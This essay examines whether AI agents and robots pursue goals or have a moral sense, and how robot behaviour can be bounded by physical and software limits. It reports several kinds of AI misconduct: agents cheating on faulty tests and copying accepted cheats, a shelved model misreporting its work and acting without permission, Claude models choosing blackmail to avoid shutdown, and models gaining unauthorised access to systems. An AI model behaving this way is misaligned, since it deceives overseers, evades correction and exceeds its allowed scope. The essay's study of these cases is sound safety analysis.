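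Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread, and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

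Some of the cheating probably wasn't copying. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail the faulty test without cheating. But copying is the best explanation for most of the difference in cheating between agents who saw an honest record and agents who saw one with an accepted cheat, because the experimenter controlled what they saw.

Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell how much of the cheating is copied. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to make unproven mathematical conjectures trivially true. The trick then spread through a shared library of accepted proofs. In another incident, agents found cheating methods on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the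 board if they hadn't already been looking for ways to cheat.

### Were the agents pursuing a goal?

The cheating in Vaid's experiments was not random. In the first experiment, the agents that cheated each wrote their own code, so their methods varied, but all of them passed the faulty test. Agents also cheated far more often after learning that passing the tests would get their work accepted, which fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent.

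But a desire for acceptance doesn't explain everything, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Vaid offers two explanations that could both be right. Seeing an accepted cheat may act as permission to cheat, and it also gives agents a working method. An experiment with agents working alone supports the second explanation. When they were shown a cheat without being told who wrote it or whether anyone had accepted it, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who weren't shown one. Language models readily imitate examples in their input, whether or not the examples serve a goal.

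The tendency to cheat also didn't last as well as one might expect a goal to. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

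The model's weights were the same throughout, so the agents' behaviour depended heavily on what was in the conversation. While an agent could see an accepted cheat, the goal of passing the test explained its behaviour fairly well. There is much less evidence that the model had a lasting goal of its own. The results are limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

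### The model that OpenAI shelved

Developers sometimes find unwanted tendencies before they release a model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, September 28, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

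The change reversed an improvement OpenAI had reported, that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Zeff, GPT-6.1 was more capable than the company's previous models at completing difficult tasks without help. At least in this case, greater capability didn't make the model better at staying within its scope.

Worse results on such tests are evidence of a tendency, but they don't establish what causes it. If a model reports that it ran a check when it didn't, it may be hiding the omission, or it may have lost track of what it did. A confused model should sometimes also report that it skipped a check it had run, so if nearly all its false reports make its work look better, confusion is a poor explanation.

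Pushing ahead without permission is easier to understand as goal-directed behaviour, because it helps to finish the task. A model doesn't need a secret aim to do this. A household robot with the same tendency, asked to put away the aspirin, might force open a locked medicine cabinet. Its owner would have chosen the goal, and the problem would be how far the robot went to reach it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, could fairly point out that OpenAI found the problem in testing and didn't release the model. But testing catches a problem only if the tests include the situations that bring it out. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have seen 7% of agents cheat, and might not have guessed what it would do after reading a teammate's cheat.

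### The same model can fail both ways

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as tasks grew longer, while Vaid found that nearly all agents made the same kind of choice after seeing a successful cheat. The formula for error-incoherence helps explain why these results are compatible.

Suppose researchers record only whether an agent breaks a rule, with 1 for breaking it and 0 for following it. If it breaks the rule in a share *q* of its attempts, then

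error = q

bias² = q²

variance = q × (1 − q)

error-incoherence = 1 − q.

If GPT-5.6 Luna cheated equally often on every problem, its error-incoherence would be 0.93 when it worked alone (*q* = 0.07) and 0.06 when the record contained an accepted cheat (*q* = 0.94). Both incoherence figures would be lower if it cheated more on some problems than on others. Reading one file would therefore change the model from erring incoherently to cheating consistently, even though the rule stayed the same.

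So whether a model fails at random or in pursuit of a goal depends on the circumstances. The two bodies of evidence suggest that errors will be scattered when a task is long and difficult, and more consistent when a forbidden shortcut is available and seems to work. Scattered errors in tests don't show that a model will never misbehave systematically. Nor can we infer from consistent cheating in one setting that a model will cheat in others, since the model that cheated almost every time when it could see a cheat that had been accepted rarely cheated when it worked alone.

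Neither study tested a robot, and both used tasks in which mistakes did no physical damage. How well their findings apply to robots depends on how robots run by language models fail.

### Robots run by language models

Published success rates are limited evidence of whether such robots fail randomly or systematically. In Artificial Analysis's test of language models on a simulated humanoid, no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. If researchers record only success or failure, *q* is 1 and the error-incoherence is 0, so the failures look perfectly systematic. But a robot might have failed differently each time, by dropping a shirt on one attempt, failing to open the door on another and falling over on a third.

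Tests on physical robots raise the same problem. In XDOF's test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on average across the 16 tasks. That average is consistent with any error-incoherence from 0, if the model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, to 0.41, if it succeeded equally often at every task.

These failures look more like a lack of skill than the pursuit of another goal. The models did well at some tasks and badly at others that need different abilities, and a lack of skill is enough to explain why a robot can't get a shirt into a washing machine. This reading is tentative, because a robot that consistently pursued the wrong goal could have the same success rate.

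To find out, researchers would have to record what the robot did instead. They could give it the same basket of laundry 30 times and note where each sock ended up. If the socks were scattered across the floor, the robot probably lacked the skill to do the job. If they kept ending up in the dishwasher, the researchers could move the dishwasher. If the robot then carried the socks to the dishwasher's new position, it would be skilfully doing the wrong thing. The hospital robot that drove to the pharmacy's old location did so too, but this robot would also be able to adapt.

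Vaid's results suggest that robots that learn from each other's notes should also be tested with those notes. Suppose a company's delivery robots share a log, and its software marks a delivery as accepted when a robot sends a photo of the parcel outside a door. One robot leaves a parcel outside the nearest door instead of the customer's and photographs it there. The log now contains an accepted shortcut that every other robot can read. Delivering parcels differs from writing code, so the other robots may be much less likely to copy the shortcut than Vaid's agents were. But if the company tests each robot alone with an empty log, it won't find out whether they copy it until parcels start going missing.

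## Could a robot have a moral sense?

If a human courier left a parcel outside the wrong door to save time, most people would say he had done something wrong. They would be assuming that he could recognise what the customer could lose, that this could have moved him to walk to the right door, and that they can rightly hold him responsible for not doing so. Someone who denies that a robot has a moral sense may be denying any of these things.

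People can have one ability without the others. A con man may know exactly how much his victims will suffer and not care. A three-year-old may cry because she has hurt her brother, but nobody holds her responsible the way they would an adult. If a moral sense means recognising moral considerations and being moved by them, the child has the beginnings of one, though she is not yet a moral agent.

Engineers often aim for something less demanding than a moral sense. In RPI's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz describes moral competence as, roughly, the ability to learn, reason with, follow and discuss society's laws and conventions. Someone could have that ability and still obey the law only because they fear prison.

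### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, classifies machines by the part that ethics plays in what they do.

| Kind of agent | What qualifies it | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A digital watch that helps its owner to be on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, such as safety, into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
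| Explicit ethical agent | It can identify ethical information in many situations and resolve conflicts between principles | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human |

An ethical impact agent can turn from helpful to harmful without anyone modifying it. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, so it treats 2001, stored as 01, as earlier than 1999. Until the end of 1999, such a program could correctly find a patient's latest allergy record. After that, it might show doctors an old one, and they might prescribe a drug that the patient had since become allergic to. The fault was in the code from the start. The program never contained anything about patients' welfare, so the help and harm it caused are not evidence of a moral sense.

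Moor thinks an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics, while a cash machine only acts in accordance with it. This goes further than his definition allows. A professor of ethics may correctly conclude that she should return a borrowed book, and still keep it. Likewise, a program may calculate which action is right, but a programmer has to connect that result to the motors, and could connect it so that the robot does the opposite.

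In 2009, Moor proposed judging a robot's ethical competence by experiment. Researchers could compare its decisions with people's or, since people disagree about ethics, ask the robot to justify its decisions. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would accept that it was competent in the area tested. This was a demanding test at the time, but language models can now write a persuasive justification for almost anything, including a decision they didn't make, so a good justification is weaker evidence than it was then.

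### A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had equipped real robots with moral principles, even limited ones. Susan and Michael Anderson ran one of them, described in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They programmed a small humanoid called Nao to remind patients to take their medicine and to email a supervisor, usually a doctor, when a refusal became dangerous. The robot had to balance three duties: making sure the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing harm from a missed dose, and respecting the patient's right to decide.

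The Andersons used a learning program to find the rule for balancing these duties instead of writing it themselves. They gave the program cases in which people had judged certain decisions to be right, and it derived the principle that the robot should challenge a refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. They then built this principle into the robot.

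For each medicine, the doctor enters the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long the harm would take to occur or the benefit to disappear. The robot recalculates how well it is fulfilling each duty as time passes. It might therefore let a patient refuse a vitamin pill for days, but remind her about a heart drug within the hour and then contact the doctor.

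The robot could choose only among a few actions, such as reminding the patient, waiting and notifying the doctor. The Andersons also assumed that every patient was a competent adult. For a patient with dementia, the hardest moral question may be whether her refusal is really her own decision, and their assumption meant the robot never had to consider it. The robot also relied on numbers the doctor had entered, which would not change if she refused because yesterday's pill had made her sick.

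### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which it used to predict the results of its possible actions. In their example, a robot and a woman are heading towards a hole. The software scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the woman |
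|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and bump into her | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the woman, so here it bumps into her. If every action were equally safe for her, it would choose one that was safe for itself.

In the experiment, a second small wheeled robot stood in for the woman, and a marked square on the floor stood in for the hole. Every half second, software on a nearby laptop simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible actions. The first robot intercepted the second every time.

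The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. The rescuer often had time to save one robot, but it set off towards the first, turned towards the second, and reached neither. It decided afresh every half second, and its program gave no priority to finishing a rescue it had begun. Winfield had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write such a rule.

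A person who hesitates between two drowning children may be horrified by the thought of abandoning either. The robot hesitated because it lacked an instruction, and an engineer could probably have fixed this by making it stick with its first choice. It also couldn't recognise danger anywhere else or respond to changes in its environment, because the researchers had told it where the hole was and programmed its model of the world in advance.

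Its rule resembles Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Moor points out that a robot that applied this law thoroughly might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. It might, for example, refuse to let her climb a ladder.

Winfield and Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, disagree about how to classify the robot. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield calls it an explicit ethical agent because it works out the consequences of its possible actions and uses an ethical rule to choose one. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie" that can neither choose how to behave nor justify what it did. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Sharkey puts it closer to the cash machine because it handles only one situation. Sharkey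 is right by Moor's definition, which requires an explicit ethical agent to cope with a variety of situations.

Sharkey also describes a later experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield used much the same approach to make robots that either helped or hindered a player, a second robot standing in for a human. All three versions could recognise which of two targets was the right one for the player. The first pointed out the mistake when the player headed for the wrong target. The second raced to the right target and blocked the way. The third deliberately sent the player to the wrong target.

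### Allowing only what a robot can prove is permitted

Bringsjord, who argued that the robot PERI could not choose freely whether to drop its globe, has also proposed a way to make robots behave ethically. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) suggest that people choose an ethical code, translate it into formal logic, and let a robot act only if it can prove that the code permits the action. If its software can't determine whether the action is permitted, the robot stops and waits for people to decide.

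One example is an intensive care unit with two robots. The first looks after a woman on life support who is expected to recover, and could switch off the life support to give her organs to five other people. The second looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The software checks which of four ethical codes guarantees that both patients get proper care. A code that forbids only the delay isn't enough, because it has no rule about life support. The software finds a proof only for the code that forbids both actions.

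Such a proof shows that the robots will follow the code, but not that the code is good. One of the other codes requires the first robot to end the woman's life support and the second to withhold the painkiller. If the hospital chose that code, the same method would ensure that the robots followed it.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also has trouble when people break the rules, and illustrate this with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

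1. Jones ought to perform an operation that will save a patient's life.
2. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient that he will.
3. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. He doesn't operate.

These statements seem consistent, and hospitals must sometimes face situations like this. But in standard deontic logic, which formalises obligation and permission, statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Together, these conclusions contradict an axiom of the logic. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove that any action was permitted. Other logics can handle such cases, and the researchers were working on adapting them.

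They also accept that proofs may take a long time and that their method is useless where nobody can write down a suitable code. They strongly recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations if experts can't express the governing principles in clear language.

### Arguments that no robot can be a moral agent

Some philosophers think that better engineering could never make a robot a moral agent. According to Sharkey's summary, Deborah Johnson argues that computers have moral effects but lack the freedom people have to act on their intentions. A landmine may explode long after the people who laid it have gone home, but they are still responsible for what it does. Johnson thinks people would also be responsible for a mine that assessed its surroundings before exploding, because people would have developed the rules it used.

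Johnson's landmine example supports her conclusion about people better than her conclusion about machines. A man who hires an arsonist is responsible for the fire, but so is the arsonist. So the fact that people are responsible for what a machine does doesn't prove that the machine isn't. To prove that, Johnson needs her claim that machines have no intentions of their own, and whether that claim is true depends on what intentions are. List's account of agency suggests that a system has intentions whenever they best explain what it does, in which case some machines may have them. Johnson has a stronger case if intentions require consciousness, but she then needs to explain why they do.

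Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, philosophers who write about autonomous weapons, argue that a machine can't act for reasons, so even if it does the right thing, it can't do it for the right reason. Reasons matter when we judge people. One nurse may bring a patient water because he is thirsty, while another does it because her supervisor is watching. They do the same thing, but only the first deserves much praise.

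The difference between the nurses would show when the supervisor left, and researchers can give a robot the same test. If a care robot keeps bringing a patient water when nobody is watching, but stops when he isn't thirsty, his thirst explains its behaviour better than supervision does. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that a robot may respond to thirst without grasping that thirst is a reason to help. If grasping a reason means being able to weigh it against others and apply it in new situations, researchers can test for that too. If it means having a certain conscious experience, the argument becomes one about feeling.

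The argument from feeling has several versions. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares a robot that follows moral rules without emotions to a psychopath. Sharkey cites Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the way mammals care for their young and feel anxious when they are in danger. Sharkey also cites Bonnie Docherty, who argues that robots shouldn't decide to kill in war because they can't feel how serious it is to harm someone.

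Sharkey discusses a reply by Jesse Prinz, who denies that morality requires empathy. Prinz argues that empathy is biased and not very motivating, and that the behaviour of psychopaths doesn't prove morality requires it, because they also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment. But this does little to support the idea that robots could have a moral sense, because Prinz thinks moral judgement and motivation require other emotions, such as anger.

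A better reply is that something other than feelings could lead a robot to act morally. Immanuel Kant described a man who has lost all sympathy for others but still helps them out of duty, and thought that his actions had particular moral worth. The Andersons add that emotions often lead people to behave badly, and that a machine could take people's feelings into account without having any itself. According to Sharkey, the psychologist Bertram Malle suggests that robots will need less empathy because they won't tend to be selfish.

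Malle's suggestion looks too hopeful after Vaid's experiments, in which AI agents cheated far more often when they could see that cheating would get their work accepted. The agents needn't have been selfish to cheat. A machine trained to succeed may face something that works like temptation, in which case it also needs something like a conscience.

None of these arguments rules out a robot *recognising* what matters morally. The dispute about feeling is mainly about whether anything could motivate it. If motivation requires feeling, good behaviour alone can't show that a robot has a moral sense. But experiments can provide evidence of one if moral considerations only need to guide the robot's actions reliably.

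### Upbringing and programming

Another objection is that any morality a robot has must belong to its makers. Sharkey cites Patrick Hew, who argues that a machine deserves moral praise only if its rules and the mechanisms that produce them don't come entirely from people outside it. Hew thinks machine learning doesn't meet this condition, because people supply the rules for learning.

But people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hew could reply that nobody designed a child's ability to learn, but that difference doesn't seem to matter. If doctors had edited a woman's genes before she was born to make her learn faster, she could still grow up to be as responsible as anyone else.

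The ability to criticise the rules one has been given matters more than where they came from. Sharkey describes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", software that would block a military robot's action if it broke the laws of war. Arkin tested it only in simulation. Andreas Matthias objected that such a program, unlike a soldier, could never question a command or refuse to carry out an immoral one. People can usually question even the rules they were brought up with. For example, a girl whose grandfather taught her to be fair may eventually tell him that he is being unfair to her brother.

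The Andersons' robot can't criticise its principle, because nothing in its program allows it to. Language models can easily write such criticism, but what they write may have little effect on what they do. So being programmed doesn't rule out a moral sense, though many programmed machines lack abilities that seem necessary for one.

Some researchers have tried to make training more like upbringing. Malle thinks that norms are too subtle and dependent on context for anyone to write them all down, so robots should learn them from novels, films, conversations and people's corrections. Sharkey also describes an early experiment in which Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison collected stories about fetching medicine from a pharmacy and rewarded a simulated character for following the usual order of events. The character learned to get the medicine legitimately instead of stealing it. The experiment covered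 only one situation, but developers have since tried the idea on a much larger scale.

### Can AI models recognise dangerous requests?

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that nobody could simply give a robot Asimov's laws in English, because machines couldn't work directly with ordinary language. In 2009, Moor thought that computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots. Language models have since largely solved the language problem and greatly reduced the lack of common sense.

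*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests for the models that control robots. The tests cover dangers that depend on what objects are and what people do with them, not only on how forcefully a robot moves. For example, a robot could start a fire by putting a metal bowl in a microwave, even if it moved smoothly.

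The researchers also gave models "constitutions", which are lists of rules in ordinary language. Models wrote some of these rules after looking at undesirable situations that the rules were meant to prevent. Models then amended the rules automatically in response to difficult new cases, and this tended to make the rules more general. For example, a rule against putting a phone in the sink might become one about keeping electrical devices away from water. The amendments could improve results on the tests for both machine-written and human-written constitutions.

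A model that does well on such tests can recognise many more dangers than Winfield's robot, which could recognise only a hole. But a test question draws attention to the danger. A robot that correctly says bleach should not go in a drinks bottle may still pour it into one while tidying the kitchen, when nobody has asked it the question. It may also notice the danger and pour the bleach anyway.

### Training Claude to behave ethically

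Anthropic has studied cases where a model recognised a moral problem and went ahead anyway. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the model learns from company emails that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often called it an "ethical gray area" and then argued that their goal was more important.

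The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then made a harmful choice, averaged over the three types of test.

| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI more often discussed its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
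| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The examples of advice worked about as well as the larger set with only 1/28 as much data, even though they were much less like the tests. In the examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice also mattered. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time.

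This is better evidence of something like a moral sense than a low score alone. A model trained only on situations like the test might just learn to avoid blackmail when it reads emails about an affair, while a model trained on giving advice has to apply what it learned to its own conduct. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate, broader set of automated checks. Training on situations like the tests lowered the test scores without a comparable improvement in those checks.

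In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved admirably. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further training by trial and error.

The model's good behaviour was less stable than a conscientious person's would be. In one test, it made more harmful choices when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. We would question how deep a person's honesty went if it depended on what name people called them. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations, and that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

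OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did no better on realistic tests than one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict when moral training will carry over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

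Claude models have also done harm outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, and in the first three incidents a configuration mistake gave them internet access. But it also blamed the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", which means starting from what one wants to do and then finding a justification for it.

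Moor's proposal to judge machines by their justifications has a further problem, because a machine's explanation may not show how it made its choice. In the experiments with examples, the "reasons" that Kutasov and colleagues refer to are explanations written for users, not a record of how the model reached its decision. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written explanation may therefore leave out what determined its choice.

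Together, the experiments give strong evidence that some AI models can recognise moral considerations in a wide range of situations. They also give some evidence that training can make models act on these considerations, though not reliably. They can't show whether a model feels anything, so they won't convince people who think a moral sense requires feeling.

The experiments don't address whether anyone could rightly hold a model responsible. When Claude chose blackmail, the researchers changed its training. Moor similarly recommends repairing or reprogramming robots that aren't full ethical agents so that they act better. This treats the machine as the cause of the harm but doesn't require anyone to blame it.

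### Should anyone build moral robots?

Even if engineers could build a robot with a moral sense, doing so might be unwise. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) argues that supporters of such robots have yet to give a good reason for selling them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a robot can work in a hospital, or another place where lives are at stake, without making moral decisions. They are responding to supporters of such machines, who often claim that robots' work in these places makes the machines inevitable. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it doesn't hurt anyone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to the operator, who still decides what to do.

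Designers can make machines safer without giving them moral reasoning, although supporters also argue that it would stop robots from hurting people. Lawnmowers, for example, have guards, and lift doors have sensors. If a machine is too unpredictable, people can restrict where they use it. The program AlphaGo may make moves in the game of Go that its designers don't expect, but those moves can't injure anyone.

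This is a convincing case against giving a lawnmower moral principles, but a weaker one against giving them to a household robot that does many jobs. A guard makes a lawnmower safer because engineers know where the blade is, whereas a robot that cooks, cleans and fetches medicine can cause harm in ways nobody has listed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that people shouldn't put such a robot in a home until it is safe. That may be right, but to be safe, the robot will probably need to recognise when a child is about to drink from the wrong bottle.

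Sharkey thinks that calling today's robots "ethical" exaggerates what they can do, and that it is more responsible to keep them out of jobs that require moral competence. A robot classroom assistant, for example, might have to decide whether a child's behaviour deserves punishment, and a robot carer might have to stop an old man from doing something risky that he enjoys. These decisions require understanding the people involved, and a mistake may do harm even if nobody is physically injured.

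Engineers can build a robot that recognises a moral problem without giving it the authority to settle it. The robot carer could notice that the old man is about to go out in the snow in his slippers, remind him that it is icy, and call his daughter if he falls, all without having the power to lock the door. Malle goes further and suggests that a morally competent robot shouldn't always have to obey people and might even be allowed to kill in some circumstances. The experiments on Claude are a good reason not to give robots that authority yet, because a model that behaved well in one setting sometimes behaved badly in another.

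## Can a robot's behaviour be bounded without predicting it?

A woman can't predict where her goat will graze. But if she ties it to a post with a five-metre rope, she can be sure it won't eat the roses ten metres from the post, even if it wants to. She only needs to know that the rope and the post will hold.

Engineers can limit a robot in much the same way. A steel block on the base of an arm stops the arm from turning past a certain angle, whatever the software commands. The block works whether a bad command results from a worn sensor, a badly chosen reward or a policy that pursues a goal nobody intended, so its designers don't need to know which to expect. This is useful when developers can't rely on training to make a model behave well in every setting. But each kind of limit guarantees only one thing, and only under certain assumptions.

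### Limits on reach, speed and force

In February 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot at work, including its tool, load and the machines around it. The standard has requirements for limiting how far a robot can move, how fast it goes, and how long it takes to stop.

Some of these limits are mechanical, like the steel block. Others are set in software and are easier to adjust, but they work only if the sensors measure the arm's position accurately. If a joint sensor reads two degrees too low, the arm can go two degrees too far.

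The standard also covers how reliably a limit must be enforced. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that every robot application must have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. By default, this function must reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The requirement applies to the function that enforces the limit, so the program that chooses the robot's movements can be much less reliable.

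At 250 millimetres per second, an arm half a metre from a technician needs at least two seconds to reach her, wherever it is heading. That usually gives her time to step away if she is watching and has somewhere to go, but even a slow arm can crush someone against a wall.

Limits on force deal with contact itself. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the part of the body as a spring. Suppose a hand can take a force of 100 newtons and has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. The most energy it can absorb within the limit is

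100² ÷ (2 × 50,000) = 0.1 joules.

If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 4 kg and the hand 1 kg, the mass that counts in the collision is 4 × 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 kg. The highest permitted speed *v* is therefore given by

½ × 0.8 × *v*² = 0.1, so *v* = 0.5 metres per second.

Below that speed, the robot can hit the hand at any moment and from any direction without exceeding the limit. But the calculation assumes that the hand is free to move away, so engineers have to treat a hand trapped against a table separately. It also assumes a blunt surface. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review from 2026, the permitted speed is proportional to the area of contact, so a tool with a tenth of the area may move only a tenth as fast.

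The limits come partly from experiments on pain. In DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), a study by Germany's accident insurers, researchers pressed on the bodies of 100 people, who pushed a button when it began to hurt. The load limit is based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold (DGUV, 2024). If "percentile" has its usual meaning, about three quarters of the people had already felt pain at that level. The limit is meant to prevent injury, but a robot that stays within it may still cause pain.

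ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in the standard, because a robot's safety around people depends on the whole application. An arm that is harmless when it carries a sponge may be dangerous at the same speed when it carries a knife.

### Fences and monitored zones

A fence guarantees that the robot can't hit anyone, as long as nobody is inside while the robot has power. This assumption can fail during maintenance, which often requires going inside the fence, and many of the factory deaths happened during maintenance. Kenji Urada climbed over the fence, so a switch that cuts the power when the gate opens wouldn't have helped him.

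Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors. The robot slows down or stops whenever a person comes closer than a protective distance, which must be long enough for the robot to stop before they meet. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives figures for a small arm that shares a workspace with people's hands. It assumes that the hand approaches at up to 0.8 metres per second and the robot at up to 0.3, and that the robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to brake. If the robot slows at a constant rate, the protective distance is as follows.

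| What the distance must cover | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The hand's approach until the robot has stopped | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 18.4 cm |
| The robot's movement before it brakes | 0.3 × 0.08 | 2.4 cm |
| The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ 2 | 2.3 cm |
| How far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it | | 8 cm |
| Errors in the measured positions of the hand and the robot | | 4 cm |
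| Total | | About 35 cm |

The figures in the table don't depend on what the robot is trying to do, but they do depend on what the person does. If she lunged at 1.6 metres per second, her hand would cover 37 cm before the robot stopped, and could hit the robot while it was still moving.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper, points out that the usual calculation assumes people move at a constant speed. It proposes accounting for their measured acceleration, partly so that robots don't slow down more than necessary. The guarantee then depends on measuring that acceleration correctly. So a maker can bound a robot's behaviour without predicting it, but usually has to assume something about how people move.

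### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

Engineers can also let a learned policy control the robot until it comes close to breaking a limit, and then have a much simpler program take over. If they can prove that the simple program always takes over in time, they don't have to prove anything about the policy's millions of weights.

Suppose a delivery robot on wheels works near a staircase. Its motors can't drive it faster than 1 metre per second, and its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. From full speed, it therefore needs at most

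1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop.

A small program checks the distance to the stairs ten times a second. If the distance is 35 cm or less, the program applies the brakes and ignores the learned policy until the robot has stopped.

If the robot starts more than 35 cm from the stairs, it can never drive over the edge, whatever the learned policy commands. When a check finds it more than 35 cm away, it can travel at most 10 cm before the next check, so it will still be more than 25 cm away. If that next check finds it within 35 cm, the brakes come on and it has room to stop. If it is still more than 35 cm away, the same reasoning applies to the following check.

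This is a formal proof of one property of one short program, which Rice's theorem allows. Computers can check much longer proofs of the same kind.

The proof's assumptions also show how the robot could still fall. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need half a metre to stop and would go down the stairs. The reasoning would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false. An assumption would also be false if the sensor didn't detect the staircase or if someone pushed the robot. And the proof covers only the stairs, so it doesn't rule out other accidents, such as running over a cat.

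The learned policy also must not be able to alter the simple program. If the robot's language model could edit the number 35, the proof would no longer apply. Developers can prevent this by running the program on a separate computer that accepts no commands from the model.

### Why switching off a humanoid isn't safe

Pressing the emergency stop on a robot arm bolted to the floor cuts the power, and the arm stops moving. But a humanoid needs power to keep its balance. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, explains that cutting a humanoid's power makes it collapse, possibly on top of someone.

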